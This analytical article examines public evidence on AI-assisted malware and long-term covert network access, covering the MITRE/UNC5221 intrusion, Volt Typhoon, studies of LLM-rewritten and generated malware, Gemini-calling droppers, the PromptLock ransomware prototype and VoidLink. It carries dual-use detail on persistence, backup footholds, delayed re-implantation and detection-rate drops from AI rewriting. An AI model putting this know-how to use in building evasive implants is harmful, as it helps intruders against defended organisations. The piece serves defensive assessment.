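# AI-Assisted Malware and Implants: What Public Cases Show About Keeping Covert Long-Term Access

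## What it takes to stay hidden inside a network

AI-assisted malware is malicious software that an AI model helps write, that calls a model while it runs, or that an AI agent directs. Spies often spend less time breaking into a network than staying hidden inside it, though public attention to AI-assisted malware goes mostly to break-ins. A government that wants to read another government's mail for a year, or to cut off a city's water if war breaks out, needs to keep its access for months without being noticed.

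A foothold is the access that an intruder holds on a machine or account inside the target's network. An implant is software that the intruder leaves on a compromised machine to keep that access, and a backdoor is one kind of implant. The operator is the person or, lately, the AI agent that decides what the implant does next. Dwell time is how long an intrusion lasts before it is discovered. On ordinary office computers and servers, the operator's main obstacle is endpoint detection and response (EDR), security software that monitors behaviour on a machine and alerts defenders.

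### One intrusion in seven stages

In their 2011 paper *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin divided an intrusion into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (C2), and actions on objectives. They called this sequence a "kill chain", a term from US military targeting doctrine. They argued that an intruder has to complete every stage, so blocking any one of them stops the intrusion.

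An intrusion at MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a widely used public catalogue of intruders' techniques, shows the stages in practice. A state-sponsored group got into NERVE, MITRE's network for research and experiments. Crumpton and Clancy (2024), in *Infiltrating Defenses*, matched the group's behaviour to UNC5221, which the Google-owned security firm Mandiant tracks as a suspected Chinese espionage group. SecurityWeek's timeline runs from December 2023 to the discovery in April 2024.

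During reconnaissance, the research and selection of a target, the intruder had to learn at least that MITRE ran equipment from the firm Ivanti that an outsider could reach. Weaponization means combining an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, with the software the intruder wants to install. The flaws in this case were zero-days, so no fix existed when the intruder first used them. They became public on 10 January 2024, when the intruder was already inside. Delivery and exploitation (sending the package and triggering it) fit this case less well, because the Lockheed Martin team worked mainly on malicious email, where someone has to open an attachment. An intruder who attacks an internet-facing appliance sends the exploit straight to the device, so no employee has to make a mistake.

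Staying inside a network begins with installation. On 11 January the intruder added another web shell, a small program on a web server that runs commands sent in web requests. The intruder also used a privileged account on MITRE's VMware system, which runs many virtual computers on shared hardware, along with a backdoor named BRICKSTORM and a further web shell. An implant receives instructions and returns results through a command-and-control (C2) channel. Typically the compromised machine connects to a server the intruder controls, and from then on the intruder has what Hutchins and colleagues call "hands on the keyboard" inside the network. The intruder reached the last stage, actions on objectives, on 19 January by taking data out.

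The kill chain ends there, but the intrusion continued. From mid-February to mid-March, the intruder kept its access to NERVE and tried but failed to reach other parts of MITRE's systems. MITRE noticed in April. The intruder was therefore inside for more than three months, stole data near the start, and afterward mainly kept its access. The kill chain has no stage for that later period. It includes installation as a step toward later stages, with lasting access as a result.

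### Surviving a restart and surviving a search

MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue sorts techniques by the intruder's purpose, or "tactic". It defines persistence as the techniques that "keep access to systems across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". Command and control covers the techniques for communicating with systems the intruder controls inside a victim's network, and intruders commonly try to make that traffic look normal. Hiding is a separate tactic. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) describes an April 2026 revision that split the old "defense evasion" heading into stealth, where the intruder leaves security tools working and tries to look ordinary to them, and defense impairment, where the intruder breaks those tools.

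When someone claims that an AI model has written a persistent implant, it is important to distinguish persistence from stealth. Shutting down a machine stops its running programs, so a persistent implant has to arrange for the machine to launch it again. A tester can check this by installing the implant, rebooting the machine and seeing whether the implant runs. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across Mandiant's investigations, BRICKSTORM's operators changed the startup files of machines they had compromised. No single test can show whether an implant will stay hidden from a defender who is looking for it. The same implant could last anywhere from an afternoon to a year, depending on which machines the defender watches, how long the logs are kept and whether anyone reads them.

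Human intruders stay hidden mostly through work they do after installation. The best public account is CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, which describes Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that has compromised American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, issued the advisory with the National Security Agency, the FBI and other partners on 7 February 2024. The agencies assess with high confidence that the group is preparing for disruptive attacks in a future crisis. Until then, it has little to do except maintain its access.

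Staying hidden inside a network takes upkeep and restraint. Volt Typhoon relies mainly on valid usernames and passwords, which stop working when people change their passwords or leave, so the group comes back for new ones. CISA and its partners reported that in one compromise it probably copied the central database of accounts from three servers over four years. In another, it copied the database twice in nine months. Once the intruders have legitimate accounts, they do very little, and in some cases they may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours to avoid setting off an alert. To be this careful, they need to know what normal activity looks like at a particular organisation, and the group studies its targets' staff, security measures and habits before it enters.

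Staying hidden inside a network takes very little malware. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC State-Sponsored Cyber Activity*, a joint fact sheet for executives, reports that Volt Typhoon does not rely on malware to maintain access. Its operators use tools already present on the victim's systems, a practice that defenders call "living off the land". CISA's advisory records exceptions, including a tunnelling program that the group planted for command and control, so it is safer to say that the group rarely uses malware than that it never does. Volt Typhoon is perhaps the most worrying long-term intruder in the public record, yet it needs hardly any implants, and a better one would not obviously have helped it.

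UNC5221 relies much more on software, and its operators have shown how to replace access that a defender removes. Yoder and colleagues found that the group typically used one copy of BRICKSTORM for most of its hands-on activity and kept two or more other compromised appliances as backups. In one case the intruder was watching the victim's incident response and adapted by installing a fresh copy after it had begun. A timer kept that copy silent until a set date months ahead, when the investigation might well have ended.

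Lockheed Martin's argument that a single block defeats the intruder works for entry, but it is weaker once the intruder is inside. In the company's own case study from March 2009, defenders stopped three malicious emails from the same adversary, the last of which carried a zero-day exploit, and the adversary never reached the final stage. When an intruder already has several footholds, removing one implant leaves the others in place and alerts the operator to the search.

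### How long human intruders last

Any claim about AI and long-term access needs a human baseline. Public figures for that baseline differ by two orders of magnitude, mostly because they measure different things.

| Dwell time | What it describes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Median of all Mandiant investigations in 2025 | Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026* |
| 122 days | Median of the espionage cases among them | Kutscher |
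| 393 days | Average for BRICKSTORM intrusions, reported September 2025 | Yoder and colleagues |
| At least five years | Some Volt Typhoon victims, reported February 2024 | CISA |

The median dwell time of 14 days, up from 11 the year before, covers spies as well as criminals who want to be paid quickly. Ransomware gangs end their own dwell time by announcing themselves, so a short stay doesn't necessarily mean that the defenders did well. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to a subset of intruders who stay longer, often on devices at the edge of the network that lack standard monitoring. The espionage median of 122 days is a better measure of how long spies stay hidden. North Korean IT workers who get hired under false pretences have the same median.

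The BRICKSTORM figure is an average, which a few very long cases can pull up, so it is not directly comparable to a median. It is also probably too low for the cases it covers. Many of these intrusions lasted longer than the victims kept their logs, so the traces of the first entry were gone by the time Mandiant arrived. In such cases, investigators count from the earliest surviving trace. Kutscher makes the same point about the common practice of keeping logs for 90 days, which leaves an organisation unable to tell how this kind of intruder got in.

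The Volt Typhoon figure is the most tentatively worded of the four. The agencies reported "indications" of access lasting at least five years in "some" victims' systems, but did not say how many victims or give the evidence for the dating. The figure does not support claims of access longer than five years. All four figures also exclude undetected intrusions.

A long stay is also weak evidence of clever software. UNC5221 puts its BRICKSTORM backdoor on appliances that cannot run standard EDR, and Yoder and colleagues note that organisations often inventory these machines poorly and do not monitor them. The choice of machine therefore explains much of those 393 days. An AI-written implant that evades an EDR product in a laboratory has solved a problem that BRICKSTORM's operators mostly avoided.

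### Three roles for AI

AI can be used in malware operations in three ways. In development-time use, a model helps write the malware, which then runs without one. The most developed public example is VoidLink, a Linux implant framework written mostly by AI. In run-time use, the malware calls a model or an AI service while running on the victim's machine. In the third, an AI agent acts as the operator and makes the decisions a person would otherwise make. One piece of malware can involve more than one of these uses, and press reports often call them all "AI malware" without distinguishing them.

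Using a model to write the implant helps with ordinary programming, such as making it restart after a reboot or run on an unusual appliance. It could also reduce how much intruders reuse, which is the weakness the kill-chain paper's whole strategy relies on. In the 2009 case, the backdoor was identical in all three emails, and a model could help an intruder make a new one for each victim. But defenders recognised the third email despite its brand-new exploit, because the sender had kept other elements from the earlier attempts. They could recognise new code on old infrastructure in much the same way. UNC5221 already avoids this problem with some extra effort, and Mandiant has found no C2 address that the group used against two victims.

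The operator is responsible for maintaining access, limiting activity and replacing access that is lost. This work requires months of judgement about a particular organisation, including when to do nothing. If AI changes how long intruders can stay, it seems most likely to do so through the operator's role, since a state has a limited number of people who can watch a quiet foothold for years. This is an inference from how human intruders behave, and it needs evidence from cases in which an AI agent held access over time.

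Mandiant's investigators had seen some malware use AI at run time by the end of 2025. Kutscher names two malware families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, that query language models while running, and a password stealer, QUIETVAULT, that looked for AI tools already installed on the victim's machine and used them to search for configuration files. But he writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and systemic failures. This judgement is based on more than 500,000 hours of investigation, but it covers only intrusions that were discovered, and only through the end of 2025.

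### Five questions for every case

Reports about AI and malware tend to establish one thing and imply several others. Five questions help to separate them.

1. Did it work? The code has to run on a real or realistic machine and do what its makers claim. A model's own statement that it has written a working backdoor does not count.
2. Did it survive interruption? Somebody must have restarted the machine, changed the password or removed a copy, and then checked whether the access was still there.
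3. Did it keep contact? An implant that relaunches but cannot reach its operator is of little use. Servers also disappear: Volt Typhoon routed its traffic through hijacked home and small-office routers until the US government disrupted that network.
4. Did it escape an active defender? Passing one antivirus scan is the low end of this. Further up come EDR with someone reading the alerts, and then people who suspect an intruder and have the authority to pull machines offline.
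5. For how long? The answer needs a start, an end and a reason for believing both. A test that lasts an hour can show that an implant restarts, but it says almost nothing about month four.

A yes to one of these questions is only modest evidence of a yes to the next, and few public tests of AI models cover the later ones. In the MITRE intrusion, the intruder had working tools, kept its access for more than three months and took data out. How much of that was due to stealth depends on how hard anyone was searching NERVE between January and April, which the dates in the timeline alone don't show.

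## Malware that rewrites its own code, from BlackMamba onward

In March 2023 HYAS Labs, the research arm of the security firm HYAS, presented BlackMamba, a prototype keylogger (a program that records what someone types). BlackMamba started without its keylogging code and obtained it from a language model while running, so the code could differ each time. Security researchers call malware polymorphic when its code changes from copy to copy but its function stays the same. The title of Dark Reading's *AI-Powered 'BlackMamba' Keylogging Attack Evades Modern EDR Security* (2023) presented the boldest claim about the prototype as fact.

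HYAS showed that a program can fetch malicious code from a language model while running and then use it. HYAS also claimed that BlackMamba evades modern EDR, but it published no performance evaluation, so outsiders can't tell how often the generated code worked or how many products it got past. The most useful missing test is a control that runs the same keylogger with fixed, hand-written code on the same machine. If an EDR product misses both versions, the changing code didn't help BlackMamba evade it.

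In *BlackMamba ChatGPT Polymorphic Malware*, SentinelOne, which sells EDR, asked whether the prototype was a wake-up call or scareware. In a SentinelOne video, the company's product detected and stopped a similar program. But staff had ChatGPT write the code and moved it into the program by hand before running it, so nothing changed at run time and the test did not replicate BlackMamba. The program also deleted Windows backup snapshots, as ransomware often does, and that alone may have triggered the detection. Neither company's demonstration does much to show whether EDR can stop this kind of malware.

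### What new code hides

The simplest way to catch malware is to check files against fingerprints of known malware, taken from either the whole file or a distinctive stretch of code. Rewriting the code breaks the match. Malware authors used ordinary software to do this long before language models existed, so a model gives them another way to vary their code rather than a new kind of disguise.

Rewriting does much less to hide what the program does. Every version of a keylogger has to capture keystrokes, store them and send them somewhere. EDR monitors for such actions as they happen, and the C2 traffic still has to go to a server that the intruder controls. A program that calls a model also leaves an extra trace by connecting to an AI service, under an account that the provider can close. That connection may pass unnoticed on an office laptop whose owner uses chatbots all day, but it would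 look odd on a database server.

Polymorphism could still help a long-term intruder after a defender finds one copy of an implant, because defenders usually respond by searching every other machine for the same file. If each copy on UNC5221's spare appliances had different code, a search by fingerprint would miss them. The defender would have to search by behaviour or network connections, which takes longer. None of the public studies of AI-written malware tests this use.

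### Rewriting old malware: LLMalMorph

*LLMalMorph* (2025) has the most detailed public numbers on models rewriting existing malware. The researchers took the source code of ten Windows programs, from 230 to about 8,000 lines long, and had Codestral-22B, an open model small enough to run on a single graphics card, rewrite them one function at a time. They submitted each of the 618 resulting variants three times to VirusTotal, which runs a file through dozens of antivirus engines, and averaged the share of engines that flagged it.

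Of the 618 variants, 449 (73%) had a lower detection rate than the program they came from. The size of the drop varied widely. The table covers the seven programs with a published average.

| Program | Engines flagging the original | Engines flagging the average variant | Less-detected variants that kept their function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exeinfector (virus) | 72.0% | 40.7% | 75.0% |
| RansomWar (ransomware) | 65.7% | 50.3% | 55.6% |
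| HiddenVNC (remote-control bot) | 76.5% | 64.7% | 75.0% |
| Dexter (payment-terminal trojan) | 83.0% | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| Fungus (general crimeware) | 73.6% | 63.2% | 31.5% |
| Conti (ransomware) | 65.3% | 63.7% | 19.6% |
| Babuk (ransomware) | 71.8% | 70.3% | 30.0% |

Exeinfector, the only large success, is also the shortest program. At least half of the engines still flagged the average variant of each of the other six. Nearly two-thirds flagged the average variant of HiddenVNC, which is perhaps the closest of these to an implant.

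The last column matters because a program that no longer does anything malicious should be harder to detect. The researchers recorded the requests that each program made to Windows, and counted a variant as working if it reproduced at least 96% of the original sequence in order. They tested only variants with reduced detection. The share that passed ranged from 20% for Conti to 86% for the ransomware RedPetya, and was below half for five of the ten programs. With Conti, the model had altered functions that the program depends on, so some of the apparent evasion came from breaking the program.

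One researcher with expertise in this kind of malware needed only 13.67 hours to get the 618 variants to compile, an average of 1.3 minutes each. But each variant in a series contained the previous one plus one more rewritten function, so earlier repairs carried over. The average is therefore a poor guide to how long it would take to make a single variant from scratch, and the variants are far from independent trials. An intruder would also need the source code, which is hard to get for most malware.

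*LLMalMorph* also reports success rates of up to 91% against a machine-learning detector, but that figure comes from the best of 24 combinations of program and rewriting style. Of the three such detectors initially tried, two flagged none of the ten original programs at the chosen threshold, and the third, Malgraph, flagged only four. That left four programs to test against Malgraph, each rewritten in six styles. In 15 of the 24 combinations, no variant got past it.

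The researchers made one comparison with a tool that uses no language model, Malguise, which alters finished programs directly. They ran it on the four programs that Malgraph had flagged. On VirusTotal, the model's variants had detection rates 2.4 to 6.0 percentage points lower than Malguise's for three programs and slightly higher for the fourth. The comparison wasn't quite fair to Malguise, which was set to evade Malgraph rather than VirusTotal's engines. Even so, the model's advantage looks modest.

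### Writing new malware: MalGEN and the PowerShell study

Malware written from scratch doesn't match any known file. *MalGEN* (Saha and Shukla, 2025) gave eight small open models 120 descriptions of malicious objectives, each for both Windows and Linux, for a total of 1,920 attempts. The system split each objective into steps, had a model write code for each step, and joined the pieces into one program. It produced 977 executables, or 51% of attempts. When a single model did the whole job in one go, the success rate was 30%.

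Saha and Shukla checked the programs' behaviour by running them in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does. They kept it off the network and reset it after each run. They then labelled the recorded actions with techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, and the typical program showed between eight and ten. The labels show that the programs ran and did suspicious things, but the study doesn't report how often they achieved the objectives they were written for.

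On VirusTotal, 45.7% of the programs weren't flagged by any engine. Saha and Shukla take this as evidence of gaps in current defences. They may be right, but the study didn't compare these programs with new malware written by people, which also has no known fingerprint at first. The most common capability was scanning, found in 67% of the programs. Plenty of legitimate software also looks through files and system settings, so an engine that doesn't flag such a program hasn't obviously made a mistake.

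In *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (June 2026), Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues tested how closely a small model can reproduce real malware written in PowerShell, a scripting language built into Windows. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Early trials suggested that the unmodified models weren't accurate enough, so the researchers trained them further on malicious scripts paired with written descriptions. They then gave the models descriptions of scripts held back from training, and ran each generated script and its real counterpart on identical virtual machines.

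They scored the scripts with 198 detection rules, most of them from a public collection that defenders use. For each pair they took the set of rules that the generated script triggered, *G*, and the set that the real one triggered, *T*, and calculated the Jaccard index:

J = |G ∩ T| / |G ∪ T|

If the real script triggers rules A, B, C and D and the generated one triggers A, B, C and E, they share three rules out of five, and J is 60%. The best model's median J over 212 scripts was 84.5%, and 48.4% of its generated scripts triggered exactly the same rules as the originals. Compressing that model to run on weaker hardware reduced exact matches to 35.9%.

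These scores are high for such small models, but the task was easier than it sounds. The test set combined 15% of the 817 full scripts with 10% of 1,127 one-line commands, so nearly half of it was single commands. The descriptions also listed the operations step by step and named the parts of Windows involved, so anyone able to write one would already know how the malware works.

The score also measures something close to the opposite of stealth, since a generated script does well when it sets off the same alarms as the original. Pianese and colleagues found that generated scripts often triggered the same rules as the real ones despite differing a good deal as text, so a defender using those rules would catch a rewritten script about as well as the original. This is probably the best experimental support for the argument that rewriting malware's code leaves its behaviour visible.

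None of these studies tested whether an implant survives or keeps contact. *LLMalMorph* didn't examine persistence or C2. Some of the objectives in *MalGEN* included a persistence step, but its sandbox was reset after every run, so it couldn't show that anything lasted. C2 behaviour was rare, which Saha and Shukla attribute to the lack of outside servers. The PowerShell study came closest, with 38 rules for persistence and 18 for C2. It could record a script's attempts to arrange its own restart or contact a server, with a simulated network supplying the replies, but nobody restarted the machine to see what was left. Pianese and colleagues had also switched off the machine's security software, and they say they did not set out to show evasion of working EDR.

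All three studies used small open models, the largest with 22 billion parameters. A stronger model would presumably break fewer programs, so the figures on working code are probably lower than what is possible now, though a stronger model wouldn't change what VirusTotal measures.

### What Google found outside the laboratory

Google has reported on four malware families in which AI helped disguise the code. Two look like experiments, and the other two come from operations against victims.

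PROMPTFLUX is the closest malware to BlackMamba that someone other than a researcher seems to have built. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes it as a dropper, a program that installs other software, first identified in June 2025. It was designed to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its source code and then save the new version where Windows would launch it at the next login, which would combine polymorphism with persistence. But the developer had disabled the self-updating function in the samples Google examined. Google rated the malware experimental, the same status it gave PromptLock, a ransomware prototype directed by a language model. It found no demonstrated ability to compromise a victim's device or network, and it shut down the accounts and other assets involved.

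The same Google report opens by saying that adversaries are deploying AI-enabled malware in active operations, but this refers to families other than PROMPTFLUX. One of them, PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state group APT28 used against Ukraine, called a model at runtime to generate commands for collecting files, not to rewrite its own code.

One version of PROMPTFLUX contained instructions to rewrite its entire code every hour. This seems like a poor design for a long stay. Over 122 days, the median length of an espionage intrusion according to Mandiant, hourly rewriting would require more than 2,900 requests to an outside service, making it far less restrained than Volt Typhoon.

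Each rewrite can also break the program, and with hourly rewrites even rare failures add up quickly. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of failing and starts from the last version, and nothing checks the result, the chance that the malware still works is about 79% after a day (0.99²⁴) and about 18% after a week (0.99¹⁶⁸). These figures are illustrative, since a careful developer would test new versions and keep an old one in reserve.

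HONESTCUE, which Google first observed in September 2025, uses the model more narrowly. Google Threat Intelligence Group's February *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a program that obtains code from Gemini for its second stage, which downloads and starts another piece of malware. The generated code runs in memory and leaves no payload file on disk for a scanner to examine. Google thinks that one person or a small group with limited skills made HONESTCUE, probably as a proof of concept, and has not linked it to any known group. The May 2026 edition gives a somewhat different account, saying that HONESTCUE requests new disguises for its own code, which sounds more like PROMPTFLUX. The February account is safer to rely on because it examines the samples in detail.

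CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM are the two malware families that intruders used against victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) that intruders with suspected links to Russia deployed both against organisations in Ukraine. The report does not describe either as rewriting itself. A model wrote filler code during development, which surrounds the malicious code to make the program look more ordinary. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times only to look like routine administration.

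The filler also helped the investigators, because comments in CANFAIL's source code, apparently left by the model, point out which blocks are unused. Google doesn't report detection rates for either family, a comparison with a version that lacks the filler, or how long the intruders stayed. There is good evidence that intruders have used AI-written disguise in live operations, but no public evidence on whether it helped them keep access longer.

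### From a missed file to a hidden intruder

Much of the alarm about polymorphic AI malware assumes that if scanners missed the file, the intruder stayed hidden. For that to follow, the security product on the victim's machine must also miss the file, and neither the program's behaviour nor anything the operator does afterward can raise an alert. These conditions must hold for months, including any period when someone is actively searching.

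VirusTotal results are weak evidence even for the first of these. VirusTotal's *Why don't you have statistics comparing antivirus performance?* warns that the service runs command-line versions of antivirus engines, which may lack the behavioural analysis and firewalls of the desktop products. Virus Bulletin's *Low VirusTotal detection rates for new malware, do they matter?* (2015) also pointed out that a low score doesn't mean the malware would be allowed to run. Conversely, a file that VirusTotal flags might get past a customer's desktop product, because vendors, according to VirusTotal, often tune their engines more aggressively for the service than for their customers.

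*MalGEN* partly tests whether malware that file scanners miss also escapes detection by its behaviour. Saha and Shukla trained seven standard classifiers on recordings of how ordinary malware and harmless programs behaved, then applied them to recordings of the generated malware. The classifiers caught between 63% and 76% of it. No VirusTotal engine had flagged 45.7% of the generated files, and the best classifier missed 24%. Even if every file it missed was among those unflagged ones, it must have caught at least 47% of them, assuming the 76% applies to the whole set of 977.

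This is encouraging for defenders, but less than it looks, because the classifier's scores on ordinary test data imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless programs. That is too many false alarms for a company that runs thousands of programs. A stricter threshold would catch fewer of the generated programs, and the study doesn't report how many fewer. *LLMalMorph* limited false alarms to 0.1% for its detectors, which examined files rather than behaviour, and at that limit two of the three missed even the unmodified malware.

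A clean result on the day of upload also may not last, because VirusTotal forwards missed samples to antivirus companies. This may have happened with HONESTCUE. A single account had submitted its samples, possibly to see whether antivirus products would catch them, and this was one of the clues that led Google to suspect a lone developer or small group. None of the three laboratory studies reports scanning its files again weeks later, which would be an easy way to find out how long they evade detection.

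## PromptLock, a ransomware prototype directed by a language model

On the morning of 26 August 2025, Anton Cherepanov of the Slovak security firm ESET found a ransomware sample on VirusTotal that used a language model to write its code as it ran. Ransomware locks or steals a victim's files so that an intruder can demand payment. ESET named the sample PromptLock and announced it later that day as the first known AI-powered ransomware, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU’s Work* (2025).

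PromptLock was a New York University research prototype that its makers call Ransomware 3.0. Md Raz, a doctoral student and lead author of the paper on it, said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that his team had uploaded the program during final testing. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned of the program's origin two days after the announcement. ESET added an update to its page on 3 September.

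### What ESET claimed

ESET (2025) thought PromptLock was a proof of concept or unfinished work, and did not claim to have seen it in an attack. But Tom's Hardware, in *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project*, and CyberScoop both wrote that ESET had reported finding it "in the wild", meaning in circulation. Raz told CyberScoop that this presentation made the coverage so widespread.

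There were early signs that PromptLock came from a laboratory. Toby Lewis of the security firm Darktrace told ReversingLabs that one source had uploaded several samples within a short time, which suggested a researcher testing whether security tools would detect them. The university's publicity also overstated what the prototype does. NYU Tandon described a system that handles every step from "breaking into computer systems" onward, but the prototype starts on a machine that the intruder has already broken into.

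ESET continued to call PromptLock the first AI-powered ransomware after learning where the program came from. The claim seems right in a narrow sense, because no earlier ransomware is publicly known to have a model write each stage of the attack while it runs. But Recorded Future's *AI Malware* lists an earlier prototype, MalTerminal, in which a model wrote ransomware when a person asked for it. Recorded Future also counts four "first-ever" AI malware reports between July and November 2025, and puts PromptLock at the lowest of its five maturity levels, which is for experiments. "First AI-powered ransomware" was a poor headline for a program with no victims, even though ESET's text included the necessary caveat.

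### How the program works

PromptLock contains instructions in plain English where ordinary ransomware contains finished code for finding and encrypting files. It sends these instructions to a language model one task at a time. For most tasks, the model writes a short script suited to the machine, and the program runs it. The model then reads a log of the run. If the script failed, the model receives a description of the problem and tries again; if it worked, the output goes into the next task.

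Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware 3.0*, divide the attack into four phases:

1. **Reconnaissance:** the program identifies the machine and lists the user's files.
2. **Leverage:** the model picks out files that look sensitive and tries to read them.
3. **Launch:** the model chooses whether to steal, encrypt or destroy those files, then writes the code to do it.
4. **Notification:** the model writes a ransom note addressed to the victim.

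BlackMamba also fetched malicious code from a model, but PromptLock adds error correction and lets the model choose some of what to do next. But the researchers fixed the order of the tasks and the three possible actions in advance, so the model decides much less than a human operator would.

### How well it worked

Raz and colleagues tested the prototype on a Windows PC, a Linux company server and a small controller of the kind that runs industrial equipment. Each machine held between 200 and 500 files, ten of them sensitive. The researchers used two open models from OpenAI, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The paper reports 30 runs, ten per environment, but the published rates suggest 30 runs for each model.

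| Task | Success, larger model | Success, smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the machine | 100% | 90–100% |
| List the files | 100% | 100% |
| Pick out sensitive files | 90–100% | 70% |
| Read those files | 10–40% | 90–100% |
| Choose an action | 100% | 100% |
| Steal files (personal computer) | 70% | 50% |
| Encrypt files (company server) | 90% | 80% |
| Destroy files (controller) | 100% | 90% |
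| Write the ransom note | 100% | 100% |

Ranges in the table show the lowest and highest rates across the three environments. Raz and colleagues don't give a rate for completing the whole sequence, but it can't be higher than the rate for the hardest task. On the company server, the larger model therefore completed every task in at most 10% of runs, and the smaller model in at most 70%.

The larger model's upper limit is low because it refused to read private files, but these refusals did not stop the attack. In the one run that Raz and colleagues describe in detail, the program skipped the failed step and still encrypted the files, though the ransom note lacked personal details.

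The average share of sensitive files found is a better guide to the models' performance than the reported success rate. Raz and colleagues define success as finding all ten files, yet they report a 100% success rate for the larger model on the controller, where it found only 48% of the sensitive files on average. The larger model found an average of 83% on the personal computer and 78% on the server, while the smaller one found 78% and 72%. Many of the sensitive files on those two machines, such as a tax return and a list of exported passwords, had revealing names. On the controller, where the important files included ordinary-looking configuration files, the smaller model found 38%.

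Some of the code that ran was also incorrect. The smaller model encrypted files in eight of its ten server runs but implemented the cipher properly in only one of those. Raz and colleagues say that an intruder could adjust the decryption tool to undo most of these errors. In rare cases the files might be unrecoverable, leaving the criminal unable to restore them in return for a ransom.

A full run used about 23,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models process), which the researchers price at about $0.70 at the rates for GPT-5, a commercial OpenAI model. They ran the prototype on open models instead, partly because commercial providers block requests of this kind. The price excludes the cost of breaking in. Still, the model's share of the cost is small, and Raz and colleagues argue that this could make it worthwhile to extort victims who are too small to interest today's gangs.

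### A light footprint is not evasion

Raz and colleagues measured how visible the program was in one run of the larger model on a simulated company server. A sandbox recorded processor activity, disk use, requests to the operating system and network traffic. The model picked nine of the ten sensitive files, and the program reached the encryption step after about 75 seconds. Network traffic stayed below 30 kilobytes per second, and the program did not produce the burst of reading and rewriting that often reveals ransomware. The researchers conclude that such an attack could proceed unnoticed.

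The program was probably this quiet mostly because it encrypted so few files. Encrypting nine documents takes little work whoever wrote the code, and the study did not compare the program with a hand-written one encrypting the same files. The recording was also incomplete, since it showed only the 15 most frequent types of request to the operating system and did not capture the program overwriting the nine files.

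A light footprint could help against a security product that looks for hundreds of files changing at once, but it may not help against one that reacts to an unfamiliar program opening a file of passwords. The researchers tested neither case because they left EDR evasion out of the study. They suggest planting decoy files, which seems a good defense against this design because a program that touches only the most valuable-looking files is likely to choose a decoy.

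Reported antivirus detection of PromptLock rose within three months. Raz told CyberScoop that the uploaded program initially evaded all major antivirus vendors. An adviser at the security firm KnowBe4, interviewed in *AI Autopsy* (O’Flaherty, 2025), said that more than a third of leading scanners on VirusTotal detected it by 25 November. This is a rare public example of detection of an AI-directed program changing over time, but it doesn't show how detection would have changed if ESET had not published fingerprints of seven samples.

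Scanners could start detecting PromptLock because only part of it changes. Cherepanov said in an interview with ESET that the scripts vary between runs but the program that requests them stays the same, so security software can flag that program. The English instructions inside it are also fixed, and ESET extracted them.

Lewis went further and told ReversingLabs that any behavioural security product would still catch what he called "just generic ransomware". That is plausible, but the prediction comes from a company that sells such products. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) seems at first to confirm it. Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 on customers' machines. The firm's software raised alerts for all 12.

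These figures provide little evidence about PromptLock. Unit 42's customer records end in June 2025, two months before PromptLock appeared. Unit 42 also does not describe any of the five malware families in its 12 samples as calling a model while running. The samples include ransomware partly written with AI and ordinary malware posing as an AI application. Detecting those does not show how a product would handle a program that receives new scripts from a model every few seconds.

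### Minutes of access and months of access

Ransomware has to stay hidden only until it has copied or locked the target files, because the intruder then announces the attack to get paid. A gang that spreads through a company first may need hours or days, but PromptLock doesn't spread and started encrypting in little more than a minute. By comparison, the median espionage intrusion in Mandiant's data lasted 122 days.

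The prototype had no persistence mechanism, so it would not have survived a restart. It also had no way to spread to other machines or gain higher privileges. Raz and colleagues list all three gaps among its limitations.

PromptLock had an optional C2 server, which received stolen files and copies of the generated scripts. No operator used that server to direct the attack, since the design has the intruder give up control once the program starts. The connection to the model served partly as a C2 channel, because every new script came through it. But the model ran on another machine on the same local network, so the test didn't show whether such a connection could last for weeks across a monitored company network. Putting the model on the victim's machine would remove that traffic, but the intruder would have to hide a file of about 14 gigabytes for the smaller model or 65 for the larger.

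Extortionists can also tolerate mistakes that spies cannot. A criminal whose program fails on one machine has lost less than a dollar in model fees and can try the next victim. The smaller model's 50% success rate at stealing files might therefore be good enough for a criminal with thousands of potential victims. That rate would alarm a spy who has to take documents from one ministry's network every week without being noticed. The spy has no substitute target, and a failed script may leave a trace that starts an investigation.

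The file selection results are the most relevant to espionage, because someone who can identify the few documents worth taking can copy less and attract less attention. The models did this fairly well when the file names were informative enough. A spy's task is harder, since a document's value may depend on what a government already knows, which can rarely be inferred from a file name.

Raz and colleagues also suggest that state-backed groups could use such a program to sabotage industrial equipment. Of the three actions, destroying files on the controller succeeded most often, in 95% of runs across the two models. For a group like Volt Typhoon, though, the hard part is staying inside until a crisis comes, and PromptLock attacks as soon as someone starts it.

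## VoidLink, a Linux implant framework written mostly by AI

VoidLink is the main public example of AI-written software for long-term access, which PromptLock could not maintain. It is a framework for controlling compromised Linux machines, made up of an implant, plugins, a C2 server and a web dashboard for the operator. Check Point Research, part of the security firm Check Point, found the first samples in December 2025. According to its *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026), published on 13 January, the implant's goal appears to be stealthy long-term access, surveillance and data collection. A week later, Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) gave evidence that AI had written almost all of the framework.

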